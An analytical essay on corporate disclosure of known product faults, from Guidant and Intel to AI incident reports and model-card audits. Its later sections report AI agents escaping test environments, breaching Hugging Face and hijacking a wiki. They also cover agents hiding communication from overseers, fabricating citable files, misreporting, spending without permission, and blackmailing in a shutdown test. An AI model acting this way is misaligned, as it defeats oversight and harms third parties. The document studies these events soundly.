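An implanted defibrillator gives the heart an electric shock if its rhythm becomes life-threatening. In 2002 Guidant discovered that one of its defibrillators, the Ventak Prizm 2 DR, could short-circuit when it was supposed to deliver the shock. Guidant changed its manufacturing process in April and again in November. It did not recall the old stock, and surgeons implanted about 4,000 more uncorrected devices, including 1,300 that Guidant shipped from its own inventory.

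In March 2005 a 21-year-old student with one of Guidant's older heart devices died while mountain biking. That June the company recalled about 29,000 devices of three models. *Citing Flaws Maker Recalls Heart Devices* (Meier, 2005) reported at the time that Guidant had gone more than three years without telling doctors about the flaw.

Guidant then appointed a panel of outside experts. *Report of the Independent Panel of Guidant Corporation* (Myerburg, Apostolakis and colleagues, 2006) traced the finding to a low level of the company. After a committee closed the case in April 2003, a single engineer monitored further short circuits and chose not to reopen it because Guidant had already corrected the design. The correction protected patients who received new devices but did not help those who had old ones. Guidant reopened the case in November 2004, after 21 failures. The heart-device division's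 chief medical officer had heard of the problem only that March, from a sales representative in casual conversation at a conference.

Guidant's policy was to inform doctors if a device performed worse than predicted, or if the company had a new treatment strategy to recommend. By May 2005 it knew of 26 failures among about 24,000 patients. This rate of roughly 0.1% was within its expectations, so the policy did not require a warning. The true rate was probably higher, because hospitals did not return every device for testing. Myerburg and colleagues objected that the policy gave too much weight to how often a device failed and too little to the consequences. They recommended that even one failure go to a review body if it could kill and was likely to recur. For an AI developer, this would mean escalating a single dangerous medical answer even if the model's average accuracy was excellent.

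Guidant had a serious medical argument for silence about the devices already in patients. Surgery to replace a defibrillator is risky, and the company believed that the operation was more dangerous than the flaw. The argument did not apply to the 4,000 unused devices, because surgeons could have implanted corrected ones instead at no extra surgical risk.

A committee faced this choice again with another model, the Contak Renewal. In August 2004 Guidant stopped shipping uncorrected units, but the committee advised against taking back the 368 already shipped. It proposed that salespeople blame delays on a manufacturing issue. In January 2005 the committee considered waiting, since surgeons would use most of the old units before the statistics became clear, "making the issue of pre-implant recall moot". That month Guidant also decided against sending doctors a warning letter it had drafted,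 according to FDAnews' *Court Documents Show Guidant Waited to Warn Physicians, Patients of Device Hazards*.

The silence hurt the division's US sales, which were 29% lower in the third quarter of 2005 than a year earlier, although the recalls also contributed to the drop. AI developers make a similar choice when they correct a fault in a new model while customers still use the old one. If the release notes mention only the improvement, customers who haven't upgraded may not realise that their model still has the fault.

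### Intel: how lists of chip errors became routine

A flaw in Intel's Pentium processor helped to change what chip makers disclose. Five missing entries in a table inside the chip made some divisions slightly wrong. For example, the flawed chips calculated 4,195,835 divided by 3,145,727 as 1.33374 instead of about 1.33382. Intel's engineers found the error in 1994 and prepared a correction for later chips without telling the public. Thomas Nicely, a mathematics professor, discovered it independently that year when his calculations with prime numbers disagreed. He reported it to Intel in October and then emailed other researchers, who spread the news online.

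Intel estimated that its flawed chip would give a typical spreadsheet user an error once in 27,000 years, and at first it replaced chips only for customers who could show that they needed greater accuracy. IBM, which sold computers containing the chip, estimated that some users could see an error every 24 days, and stopped shipping those computers. The estimates differed so much because the companies made different assumptions about how much arithmetic users did and what kind. An AI developer that leaves out a known limitation because it is rare makes the same kind of assumption about its customers' work. In December Intel offered to replace any flawed chip and took a charge of $475 million.

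Before the Pentium affair, chip makers often shared their lists of known errors, called errata, only with computer manufacturers and in confidence. Afterward, Intel began publishing its errata routinely. Each entry describes the error, its likely effect, any workaround, and whether Intel intends to fix it. Customers still buy the chips, even though some errors are never fixed.

Some features of chips probably made it easier for manufacturers to publish lists of known errors. Anyone with a Pentium could check the division error in seconds, so Intel could not credibly deny it. Programmers need the lists to write software that avoids the errors. And because every complex chip has errata, one more entry doesn't make a product look unusually bad. All AI models have faults too, but they are harder to confirm because a model may fail on one attempt and succeed on the next. A developer could still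 keep a public list that gave each known limitation a number, a rough frequency and a status. Customers could then see whether the developer had fixed a fault or just stopped mentioning it.

### What investigators can and cannot establish

Investigators can learn more when they have the power to demand evidence. Guidant's panel reported that the company had notified the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) about the defects, as regulations required. But the panel relied on Guidant for documents and did not check that they were complete. According to the Justice Department, Guidant pleaded guilty in 2010 to making a false statement to the FDA about the Prizm 2 and to not reporting a correction to the Renewal. The penalty was more than $296 million.

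Access to documents isn't enough if the investigator asks too narrow a question. The Los Angeles Times' *Valukas report on GM's fatal ignition switch flaws* notes that Valukas's team conducted more than 350 interviews and reviewed 41 million documents. But his law firm also worked for GM, and GM had asked him to find out why the recall took so long, as he told the Senate. In its *CAS Statement on GM Release of Valukas Report*, the Center for Auto Safety complained that he had interviewed nobody about the 2001 decision to use the weaker switch. Congressional investigators had no such tie to Boeing, but politics may have influenced their language, since the majority party's staff wrote the report, according to the House Transportation Committee's *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020). Their finding that the warning didn't work is therefore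 firmer than their phrase "culture of concealment".

Investigators also know the outcome, which makes early warnings look clearer than they did at the time. According to NASA's *Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall Space Flight Center, the Challenger commission concluded that managers "had known (or should have known)" that the joints were hazardous. That phrase covers two different failings, since only a manager who knew of the hazard could have disclosed it.

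The popular account of the Ford Pinto differs greatly from the evidence. It holds that Ford's executives knew the small car's fuel tank could catch fire in a rear-end collision, calculated that compensating victims would be cheaper than an $11 repair, and sold the car anyway. A memo with such a calculation does exist. It lists a cost of about $137 million for improving 12.5 million vehicles and a benefit of $49.5 million, mainly from preventing 180 deaths and 180 serious burns.

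But Lee and Ermann (1999), in *Pinto "Madness" as a Flawed Landmark Narrative*, pointed out that Ford had prepared the memo for the federal regulator. The memo covered fuel leaks in rollovers of American vehicles generally and was not the basis for the Pinto's design. Lee and Ermann argued that nobody at Ford had decided to sell a car they considered unsafe, and that engineers had judged the Pinto by the standards then normal for small cars. Their account does not clear Ford, whose crash tests had shown that the tank could leak, but it suggests that replacing a few callous executives would not have solved the problem.

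Another difficulty is that investigators study projects that ended badly, and these alone can't show whether engineers' warnings predicted failure. Suppose managers overruled an engineer's warning in eight of ten disasters. If they also overruled warnings in 80% of successful projects, the warnings were no guide to the outcome, but if they did so in only 20%, the warnings were valuable.

The night before Challenger's launch, managers made the mistake of looking only at the temperatures of the seven flights with damaged O-rings. These ranged from 53°F to 75°F, and the managers saw no pattern. The seventeen undamaged flights had all launched at 66°F or above. Across all 24 flights, O-rings were damaged on all four launched at 63°F or below, but on only three of the twenty launched in warmer weather. If temperature had no effect, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the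 seven damaged ones would be only about 1 in 300. Research on ignored warnings similarly lacks data on projects in which engineers objected, managers went ahead and nothing went wrong.

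## Incident reports from AI companies

AI companies sometimes publish their own account of a failure within weeks, and a few give the date staff first noticed something wrong. These accounts appear sooner than official investigations and give more detail about the model, but the company decides what to include. Two earlier failures involving self-driving cars are well documented because outsiders obtained internal emails or a law firm interviewed staff.

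### Uber and Cruise

In March 2018 Robbie Miller, a manager in Uber's self-driving unit, emailed executives and lawyers to warn that the test cars were having too many accidents. According to the email, which The Information published that December, a car was damaged nearly every other day in February. Miller wanted Uber to cut the fleet sharply and put a second person back in each car. Five days after he sent the email, one of the cars killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The only operator on board had been looking at a phone.

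Miller's email was about accidents in general and did not predict this particular crash. Federal investigators found that the software made no allowance for people crossing away from a crosswalk. Still, a second person in the car might have seen Herzberg in time. The warning had reached people with the authority to act. Five days is a short time to reform a test programme, but they could have taken the cars off the road in an afternoon. Uber suspended testing for nine months, resumed it on a small scale, and agreed in December 2020 to sell the unit to a competitor, Aurora.

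On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a car operated by Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company. The Cruise car struck her, stopped, and then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. Quinn Emanuel, the law firm Cruise hired to investigate, reported in January 2024 that more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company briefed regulators on October 3. In those meetings, Cruise's staff played a video but did not mention the dragging, and a poor internet connection may have kept some officials from seeing it.

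Quinn Emanuel found no deliberate plan to mislead and blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators. Many employees knew about the dragging, but only the few in the meetings could tell the regulators, and they relied on the video. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later. The chief executive resigned in November, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024. Cruise agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine because its written report to the federal regulator had left out the dragging.

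### The GPT-4o update

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. It began withdrawing the update three days later, after users complained that the model had become what the news article *OpenAI pledges to publish AI safety test results more often* called "overly validating".

OpenAI said on May 2 that the new version had done well in its standard tests and in a trial with a small number of users. Some expert testers, however, had said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They were mostly worried about its tone and style, and nobody in the hands-on testing specifically reported flattery. OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk of flattery for some time, but none of the tests they used to decide on a launch measured it. Managers launched the model because they gave the favourable results more weight than a few testers' unease, which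 OpenAI called the wrong decision.

The user trial was a poor check on this fault because people often enjoy flattery, at least for a few days. If users prefer a model that praises every business plan to one that points out the flaws, the trial result improves as the fault gets worse. OpenAI had also begun using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in training, which it thought had made the model more likely to flatter users. The testers were the only check that did not depend on whether users were pleased.

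OpenAI promised that concerns like those the testers raised could block a launch even when the numbers looked good. Outsiders can't easily check whether it has kept this promise, because a blocked launch leaves no public record.

OpenAI also promised to announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations. The voice-mode release notes of June 2025 did this, but the entries from August 2025 to August 2026 have no list of known limitations. OpenAI therefore seems to have kept the promise at first and then stopped.

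### What OpenAI's staff saw before the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills, the models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. The models were working as agents, which means they could use software tools and carry out long tasks on their own. They escaped their closed test environment by exploiting flaws in an internal service for downloading software. On August 26, OpenAI published a technical report with a timeline of what its staff had noticed.

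| Date in 2026 | What people at OpenAI noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and forbidden internet access | The leaders who handled the July 5 incident did not know how serious this was |
| June 27 | On-call staff traced a security alert to agents using the message board during a hacking test | They advised that the test need not stop |
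| July 5 | After an outage, responders found that someone had gained administrator control of the download service | They shut the service down and rebuilt it, and hacking tests resumed on July 7 |
| July 17 | OpenAI learned that Hugging Face had announced a breach the day before | It contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to ask about its own data |
| July 19–20 | Staff investigated a new alert and found evidence linking the agents to the breach | They stopped the tests and told Hugging Face |
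| July 21 | | OpenAI publicly acknowledged its role |

Staff had three chances to notice the problem before July 11 to 13, when the agents did most of the damage at Hugging Face. In May, people saw agents talking to each other and reaching the internet, the two behaviours that mattered most. OpenAI was still reviewing how it had handled these early signs when it published the report.

On June 27 the warning did reach people who could have stopped the test. Their decision not to stop it looks bad now, but a hacking test sets off alerts for suspicious network activity even when it is going to plan. The staff identified which test had caused the alert and may have taken that as a sufficient explanation. They also needed to check whether the agents had gone beyond what the test allowed.

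The July 5 response is harder to understand, because on-call staff had traced an alert to the message board eight days earlier. Yet according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders handling the new incident did not know about the board or the significance of the agents' communication. They treated the incident as a break-in, removed the exposed credentials and rebuilt the service. This also wiped the message board, the most visible sign of the agents' behaviour, and within days the agents had built another board.

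OpenAI's explanation is that such behaviour does not always fit neatly into the usual categories of safety or security incident. General Motors had a similar problem when its engineers classed a stalling engine as an inconvenience. A security team looks for a vulnerability to fix, and a research team may see agents passing notes as a curiosity, so neither necessarily treats the behaviour as a reason to stop. The timeline shows no sign that anyone hid the agents' behaviour before July 19, although OpenAI wrote it. Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, writes that the company missed some warnings and failed to act on others.

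OpenAI has since decided to specify which behaviours staff must escalate, which teams must respond, and who may pause a test. It now expects on-call teams to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false. This reverses the burden of proof that the Challenger engineers faced, because the people who want to continue now need evidence.

The new rule will disrupt a lot of work if most alerts are false. If two alerts in 100 are real and staff dismiss 90 of the 98 false ones in time, they will pause ten experiments, eight of them because of false alarms. Researchers who lose a day's work this way may press the on-call staff to dismiss the next alert faster, so the rule will work only if managers accept unnecessary pauses.

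OpenAI is also expanding the automatic monitoring of its models' written reasoning. It estimates that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. This estimate may be optimistic, because OpenAI improved its monitoring for the investigation, when it already knew what kind of behaviour to look for. An alert also reached a person on June 27, but that person let the test continue.

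### What OpenAI disclosed, and when

OpenAI acknowledged its role one day after finding the evidence. Keeping quiet would have been difficult, because Hugging Face had already announced the breach and had found the address of an OpenAI server in its own records.

OpenAI (2026) wrote in its first notice that its security team had "discovered this anomalous activity internally". This was true of the July 19 alert, but the notice did not mention the sightings in May and June or the July 5 incident. OpenAI labelled the findings preliminary, and staff may not yet have connected the earlier events with the breach. On July 28 it added that the models had used exposed login details for accounts on four other services during the incident, and for a few more accounts in other tests.

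OpenAI staff first publicly described the message board at a security conference on August 5. The August 26 report added what people inside the company had seen and when. Until then, for five weeks, a reader of the first notice could reasonably have believed that the July 19 alert was OpenAI's first warning.

Forlini (2026) noted in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that the report also omitted the instructions OpenAI had given the agents. The outside reviewers, METR and Redwood Research, could not account for earlier events because OpenAI had asked them to examine only July 7 to 13.

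### Incidents that outsiders found first

Nine days after the technical report, Reuters revealed that OpenAI's agents had also taken over a German website. Seetharaman and Satter's *Exclusive-OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* reported that researchers had found more than 15,000 edits by agents on DseWiki, a little-used site for programmers. The agents had used it to share ways to cheat on tasks and avoid OpenAI's restrictions. Two people familiar with the matter said OpenAI officials had known for weeks.

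It is not clear when OpenAI first found out about the agents' activity, and its public statement did not give a date (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI's AI agents secretly ran their own message board*). Willison dates the start of the activity to May 24 and notes that it fell to zero on June 22, "presumably because OpenAI shut them down", before a last flurry in early July. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI and the Wiki Incident*, infers from visits to the site by OpenAI computers that the company knew before the Hugging Face breach. The visits are suggestive, but the agents could also have stopped in June because a training run ended. If Mowshowitz is right, OpenAI had another warning it could have used to prevent the breach, whereas if it learned of the activity only in August, it was just slow to tell the public.

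The sources also disagree about whether anyone suppressed the finding. Four people told Reuters that some investigators had wanted to look more widely but met resistance from colleagues, including legal advisers. OpenAI denied that its legal team had discouraged investigation. Nolan, summarizing the Reuters story, wrote that executives had pressured employees to keep quiet. Reuters itself reported something less direct, that officials kept the matter "under wraps" while executives dealt with Hugging Face. Resistance to a wider investigation would still matter, because a company that doesn't investigate can truthfully say it knows of nothing else.

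OpenAI's spokesperson said the wiki activity was unrelated to the Hugging Face breach and so did not belong in a report on it. That fairly describes the report's scope, but the wiki incident would have changed how readers understood the breach. OpenAI had stressed that the breach occurred in a hacking test with reduced safeguards, while the wiki agents, according to Mowshowitz, were doing ordinary web searches. Customers who had assumed that such behaviour arose only in hacking tests had good reason to want to know about the wiki incident.

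Two members of Congress, Pat Ryan and Greg Casar, had asked OpenAI after the breach whether it knew of similar cases. Ryan says the company refused to answer. There was another incident. The European Commission confirmed on September 7 that it had received a report from OpenAI about the wiki, but would not say when.

Outsiders soon found other websites that agents had used. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) describes volunteers searching for them, and by September 9 Fortune (2026) put the number at 12. Anyone who knew what to look for could find the agents' messages because they were public, but most known limitations of a model leave no such trace outside the company.

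On September 5 OpenAI acknowledged that it had not publicly disclosed the wiki episode, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). It argued that the industry had no standard for reporting such incidents and that it was "past time for us to define standards" (quoted in Gizmodo). The lack of a standard explains why nobody had to report the incident, but not why OpenAI chose not to.

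### OpenAI's new reporting framework

On September 16 OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, together with six reports of models acting against their developers' intentions. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) also mentions a new process for reporting safety issues inside the company. OpenAI admitted that its earlier disclosures had been "ad hoc and less frequent than ideal". But the framework is voluntary, so OpenAI can still withhold an incident (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*).

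Some of the six reports describe faults that would matter to ordinary customers. One model answered a question with its own calculations, but its instructions required it to cite a web page, so it uploaded a file that it could cite. This happened several times, first in October 2025, but OpenAI did not give a rate, which a law firm relying on a model's citations would want to know. Another model instructed its future self, in notes, to be "transparent only if asked". If models conceal mistakes, even honest testers will record fewer faults.

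By mid-October OpenAI's disclosure page listed 19 incidents. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, reports that most had occurred in May or June and that OpenAI did not "discover or disclose" them until months later. Late discovery and late disclosure are different failings. Of the four incidents added that week, all from June, OpenAI had been unaware of three until August or September. In one, a model spent money on June 26 from a cryptocurrency wallet it had no permission to use. Most of the delay in reporting that incident came before OpenAI knew about it, since OpenAI took at least nine weeks to discover it, in September, and at most about six more to publish it.

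OpenAI uses AI models to grade other models' work. When an agent bypassed a government website's access controls to download 24 years of hospital data, the automated grader did not consistently treat this as a problem. In another incident, on October 6, a grader tried to upload fraudulent reports of its findings. OpenAI disclosed this incident within ten days. A company that relies on such graders needs people to check a sample of the graders' decisions.

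OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily disclosed similar incidents before the breach. Fortune (2026) reports that in April Anthropic disclosed that an early version of Mythos had broken out of its test environment when told to try, and that in May OpenAI described a model getting around its restrictions to post results on a public website. In July OpenAI published an account of a misbehaving internal model that it had taken offline. Mowshowitz praised the account's candour and added that OpenAI had not shared it on its official social media because it worried about seeming to advertise. The worry was reasonable, since a story about a model clever enough to escape its restrictions can impress customers as well as alarm them. Companies may therefore find it easier to disclose an escape than a dull fault such as invented citations.

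### What Anthropic found when it looked back

On July 23, two days after OpenAI's first notice, Anthropic began reviewing records of its own tests. It found three incidents in which its models had acted against real systems outside the test environment. The earliest happened in April and went unnoticed for about three months. Casar (2026) gives this account in a letter responding to Anthropic's answers to earlier questions, which Casar considered inadequate.

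Anthropic found three incidents in its review of 141,006 test runs. If each incident took up one run, that is about one in 47,000, and someone who read 1,000 randomly chosen records would have had a 2% chance of seeing any of them. Occasional spot checks would almost certainly have missed them, so Anthropic needed to search all the records. According to Casar, it did so only after OpenAI's disclosure. Meta also reported a similar incident in the weeks after the breach, according to Sabin. Companies can evidently learn what to look for from another company's disclosure, but the disclosing company has little reason to weigh that benefit to others.

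On this account, Anthropic failed to look, whereas some of OpenAI's staff saw the behaviour but the right people did not hear about it. That contrast is uncertain, however. Casar asked whether anyone at Anthropic or Irregular, a company involved in the tests, had noticed unusual activity before July 23, and wrote that Anthropic had not answered. If nobody had noticed anything, a stricter duty to disclose would have made no difference in April. Casar also asked whether Anthropic could confirm that there were only three incidents.

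## Audits of published model documentation

A company's incident reports cover only the failures it chooses to write about. But anyone can download model cards and system cards, so researchers can count what thousands of developers publish without their cooperation.

### How often model cards mention limitations

*What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) is the largest early count of what model cards contain. It covers 32,111 cards on the hosting site Hugging Face as of October 2022, two months before ChatGPT came out. Developers had filled in the training section on 74.3% of the cards but the limitations section on only 17.4%. Among the 100 most downloaded models, 39% had a limitations section.

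Liang and colleagues automatically sorted the text of completed limitations sections by topic and found that 27.2% of the sections described limitations of the model itself. The others dealt with matters such as gaps in the training data. Since only 17.4% of cards had a completed limitations section, about one card in 21 named a weakness of the model by this count, although the automatic sorting probably missed some. Disclaimers such as "not intended for production" appeared in 89.2% of the limitations sections among the top 100 cards.

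Effort partly explains the difference. Engineers already have the training settings on file, whereas Hugging Face's user research found that the sections on limitations and uses were the hardest to write. The rarest section, on environmental impact, appeared on 2% of cards, and model-building software had apparently written about 85% of those sections. But effort doesn't explain why developers filled in the limitations section less often over time while they filled in the training section more often.

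*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most downloaded open-weight models, which users can run on their own computers. By January 2026, 498 of them had a model card and 376 (75.2%) had safety information on it. Comparing this with the earlier 17.4% overstates the improvement, because the study covered only popular models and searched for safety-related keywords anywhere on the card. Many cards contained warnings such as "may generate harmful content" without describing any failure the developer had observed or the conditions that produced it, which gives a buyer very little to act on.

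Studies of smaller samples found a similar pattern. Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025) read 100 Hugging Face model cards for *AI Transparency Atlas*. Developers often mentioned limitations but rarely described them in depth, while more than 90% of the cards covered the model's architecture and test metrics. Puhlfürß and colleagues studied ten cards, including five that earlier studies had praised. All ten explained the quality of the data, training or results, but only six assessed the risks of using the model.

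### Capabilities and risks at the large developers

Thin model cards are not surprising on Hugging Face, which hosts many hobby projects, but large companies have the staff to do better. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 large companies on 100 items, with one point for each item a company adequately disclosed. At release, twelve companies published tests of their model's capabilities, but only four (AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) published tests of its risks.

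Wan and colleagues suggest a commercial reason. Good capability scores help sell a model, whereas a published risk could help a customer sue. Consistent with this, all 13 companies published their terms of use, which can help defend them in court. The index can't show how often companies disclose ordinary faults such as invented citations, because the 2025 edition merged "limitations" into "risks".

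The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to just under 41 in 2025. Some of this decline reflects reduced disclosure. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025. However, Wan and colleagues also kept only nine of the 100 items unchanged and made several others stricter. The number of companies submitting their own reports dropped from 14 to seven. In 2024, companies used these reports to disclose new information on an average of 16.6 items, so a company that stops submitting can lose many points without removing any published information. Mistral, which did not submit a report in 2025, lost 37 points, but Meta lost 29 even though it submitted one.

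Scores ranged from 14 for xAI and Midjourney to 95 for IBM, which suggests that companies have considerable choice about how open to be. The three highest scorers all sell mainly to businesses. Business customers can ask detailed questions before they sign a contract, which may have encouraged disclosure. But one company that declined to take part argued that such transparency was inappropriate for a firm serving businesses. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all scored in the middle. Wan and colleagues suspect that these companies want to avoid the bottom of the ranking but gain little from reaching the top.

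Rankings also depend heavily on what the auditors ask. In the same month that Wan and colleagues put xAI joint last, Mamirov and colleagues placed it among the best, with about 80% of the available points. Wan and colleagues scored Grok 3, and about a third of their items concerned the data, computing power and other resources used to build the model. Mamirov and colleagues gave 45% of the weight to safety tests and severe risks, which xAI's documents for the later Grok 4.1 covered in some detail. A buyer who saw only one of these scores could badly misjudge what xAI publishes.

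Documentation is thinner still for products that work as agents. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026) examined 30 widely used agents and found no public information for 135 of 240 safety entries, or 56%. The developers of 25 agents published no results from their own safety tests. Only four agents had their own system card, and developers of most chat-based agents relied on documents about the underlying model. Those documents may not cover faults that arise when the model clicks buttons or sends emails. The model's developer can't test every product built with it, and the product's developer often can't inspect the model, so each may assume that the other has checked for these faults.

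### Where developers put the information

An auditor who reads only the model card may miss information that the developer has published elsewhere. *ES-Trace* (Xu, Wang and Tan, 2026) measured this for 26 code-writing models. A language model graded what developers disclosed on 20 topics, including consent for the use of data, workers' pay and energy consumption. Grades ran from 0 for no mention to 5 for something a reader could verify, such as a figure or a link, and they matched human graders' exactly on about three quarters of entries.

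The average score was 1.77 when Xu and colleagues used only the model cards, and 2.82 when they also followed the cards' links to papers, code repositories and other documents. Technical papers alone averaged 2.47. They were the strongest source for ten of the topics, while model cards or dataset cards were the strongest for only four. The topics cover how developers build models rather than how the models fail, so the scores don't estimate how many known limitations developers disclose. But a developer could easily scatter descriptions of its models' limitations across documents in the same way.

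The table follows one fact, the energy use and carbon emissions from training OLMo 2 7B, through several places where a reader might look.

| Place | Information on energy or emissions |
|---|---|
| Emissions field in the model card | Blank |
| Model card as a whole | Emissions score of 0 out of 5 |
| Automatically generated inventory of the model's components | Names the technical paper, but lists energy use as missing |
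| Technical paper | 131 megawatt-hours and about 52 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent |

The developer had measured and published the figure, but it was missing from the places where readers would usually look. Reading only the cards can reverse a conclusion. When Xu and colleagues compared successive releases by their cards alone, they found 14 large declines in disclosure and 7 large improvements. When they included the linked documents, they found 7 declines and 16 improvements.

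Safety claims can also be scattered across documents. Samadi describes how Google divided its evidence on Gemini 3 Pro among three. The model card says the model did not reach any "Critical Capability Levels", which are Google's thresholds for dangerous abilities. A separate report defines those levels and explains why Google considered the model acceptable to release. A methodology supplement adds that some scores for rival models came from those models' developers. A customer comparing Gemini with a competitor would want to know this but might never open the supplement.

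Putting everything in one document makes it slow to read. Free Systems' *Model Cards*, a catalogue of 28 recent cards, lists the card for GPT-6 Astra at 28,000 words, or about two hours of reading. Most customers will depend on a summary such as OpenAI's seven-point overview, so whoever writes the summary largely decides what they learn.

Much of the variation between model cards seems to come from company habit. Chae and colleagues found that the use of safety terms depended more on a model's developer than on its popularity, and that downloads explained less than 1% of the variation in how thorough the documentation was. Xu and colleagues found that cards within one family of models differed by at most 0.65 points, while family averages ranged from 0.87 to 2.58. If testers' findings determined what went into a card, models with different faults should have different cards. The similarity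 within families suggests that many developers start from a template and change little. Xu's figures support this only weakly, because a company's pay and data policies probably don't change much between models.

### Cards that arrive after the launch

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 without a model card. It had promised at the White House in 2023 to publish reports on its major new models that would cover their "significant limitations in performance" (Nolan and Kahn, 2025, *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*). The launch announcement did not contain the word "safety", according to Transformer's *Google breaks its promises*.

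On April 2, 2025, Google told Fortune that it had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro before release and that further documentation was "forthcoming". Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) is dated April 16, about three weeks after the launch. The next day, *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (Kahn and Nolan, 2025) quoted a governance expert who called the card "meager".

*Experts say Gemini 2.5 safety report is too thin* (Gülen, 2025) notes that Google publishes full technical reports only for models it considers past the experimental stage, which partly explains the delay. Holding back a long report makes some sense while a model is still changing. This is a weaker reason for delaying a short model card, because people were already using the model and Google said it had already done the tests. Customers who chose Gemini in its first three weeks had the benchmark scores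 but no official list of limitations.

Google also changed the card after publishing it. In the opening paragraph of the April version, Google promised reports on dangerous capabilities, "including one coming soon". In the version dated May 9, Google replaced that promise in that paragraph with a statement that it may update its cards from time to time. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page gives only the date of the latest update, June 27, 2025, so readers who relied on it could not tell that the card first appeared in April or that customers had spent three weeks without one. Auditors who want to study delays therefore need to save dated copies as the documents come out.

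Nolan and Kahn report that OpenAI also published the system card for Deep Research, its tool for compiling reports from the web, weeks after releasing the product. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. xAI released Grok 4 that July and dated its card August 20, about six weeks later. A label such as "experimental" or "not frontier" may be accurate, but the company that chooses it is also the one that would have to publish the card. Google's White House promise had no deadline, so Google arguably kept it even if it published a card late.

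### Whether candour costs customers

In the May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic described a test in which the model played an assistant at a fictional company. Testers gave it emails showing that an engineer planned to replace it and was having an affair. The model often threatened to expose the affair, and it did so in 84% of runs even when the emails said that its replacement shared its values. Anthropic had designed the scenario to leave the model few other options.

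News outlets ran headlines about an Anthropic model that blackmailed engineers. Some articles explained that the company in the test was fictional, but a reader who saw only the headline could easily have concluded that Claude was unusually dangerous. A month later Anthropic published results for 16 models from several developers. In one version of the test, Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash attempted blackmail in 96% of runs, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did so in 80%. Anthropic drew the bad publicity because it ran the test and published the result first. Its competitors had looked better mainly because nobody had published results from the same test on their models.

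Individual employees can also face criticism for disclosing a model's behavior. That same week, Sam Bowman, an Anthropic researcher, wrote on social media that in testing, the model might contact the press or regulators if it thought a user was doing something seriously wrong. Some developers reacted angrily, apparently taking this for a product feature. Bowman deleted the post and said it was being taken out of context. A colleague who saw this might reasonably decide to mention such findings only deep in the system card.

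It is much less clear that Anthropic lost customers. The company said its annualised revenue grew from about $1 billion at the start of 2025 to more than $5 billion by August. Better models could account for that growth, and revenue might have grown faster without the headlines. Still, any commercial damage from the publicity was small enough for other things to outweigh it.

Liang and colleagues tested more directly whether documentation affects downloads. In November 2022 a Hugging Face employee wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation. Each card took about 40 minutes to write and averaged just under 600 words. The researchers compared these models' weekly downloads over the three weeks before and after the cards were added with those of 92 similar models whose cards they had not changed.

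Downloads rose by 29.0% for the 16 models in the second batch, with no significant change in the comparison group. Downloads for the 26 models in the first batch rose by 2.2%, against 2.4% in the comparison group. Liang and colleagues suggest that the Thanksgiving holiday may have hidden an effect in the first batch. This explanation isn't very convincing, because they uploaded the batches only a week apart and the holiday fell within three weeks of both. With so few models, a handful of unusual ones could have produced the difference between the batches.

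The new cards also had more of every other kind of information, including instructions and intended uses, so even a clear increase in downloads would not have shown that people prefer models whose developers disclose limitations. A better experiment would show different groups of buyers cards that are identical except that only some list known limitations. A developer could run this experiment cheaply on its own website, but might be reluctant to because the result could reflect badly on its existing cards.

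### Why a blank entry is ambiguous

Staufer and colleagues wrote "none found" when they could find no public information and "none" only when they had confirmed that something did not exist. Most audits don't make this distinction. It matters for known limitations because "none found", like a blank line in a model card, can mean that the developer never ran a test or that it kept a bad result private. It can also mean that the developer published the result somewhere the auditors didn't look.

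Auditors miss some relevant information. Wan and colleagues sent every company a draft of its scores, and the replies raised the final scores by an average of 9.7 points. They also had an AI agent search for information on six companies that had not submitted reports. On average, it found relevant material that the human researchers had overlooked on 13 of the 100 items, and missed material that they had found on eight. Staufer and colleagues received less feedback from developers. The developers of only four of the 30 agents they audited sent substantive comments, so some of the audit's 135 blank safety entries may be wrong.

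To tell whether a developer never ran a test or is hiding the result, an auditor needs evidence of what the developer knew. Searching harder for the missing result can't settle the question, but public documents occasionally provide such evidence. HubSpot, which sells software for building business agents, says that an outside firm tried to break into its Breeze agents, but it does not publish the findings. HubSpot presumably has the results, although they may be entirely reassuring.

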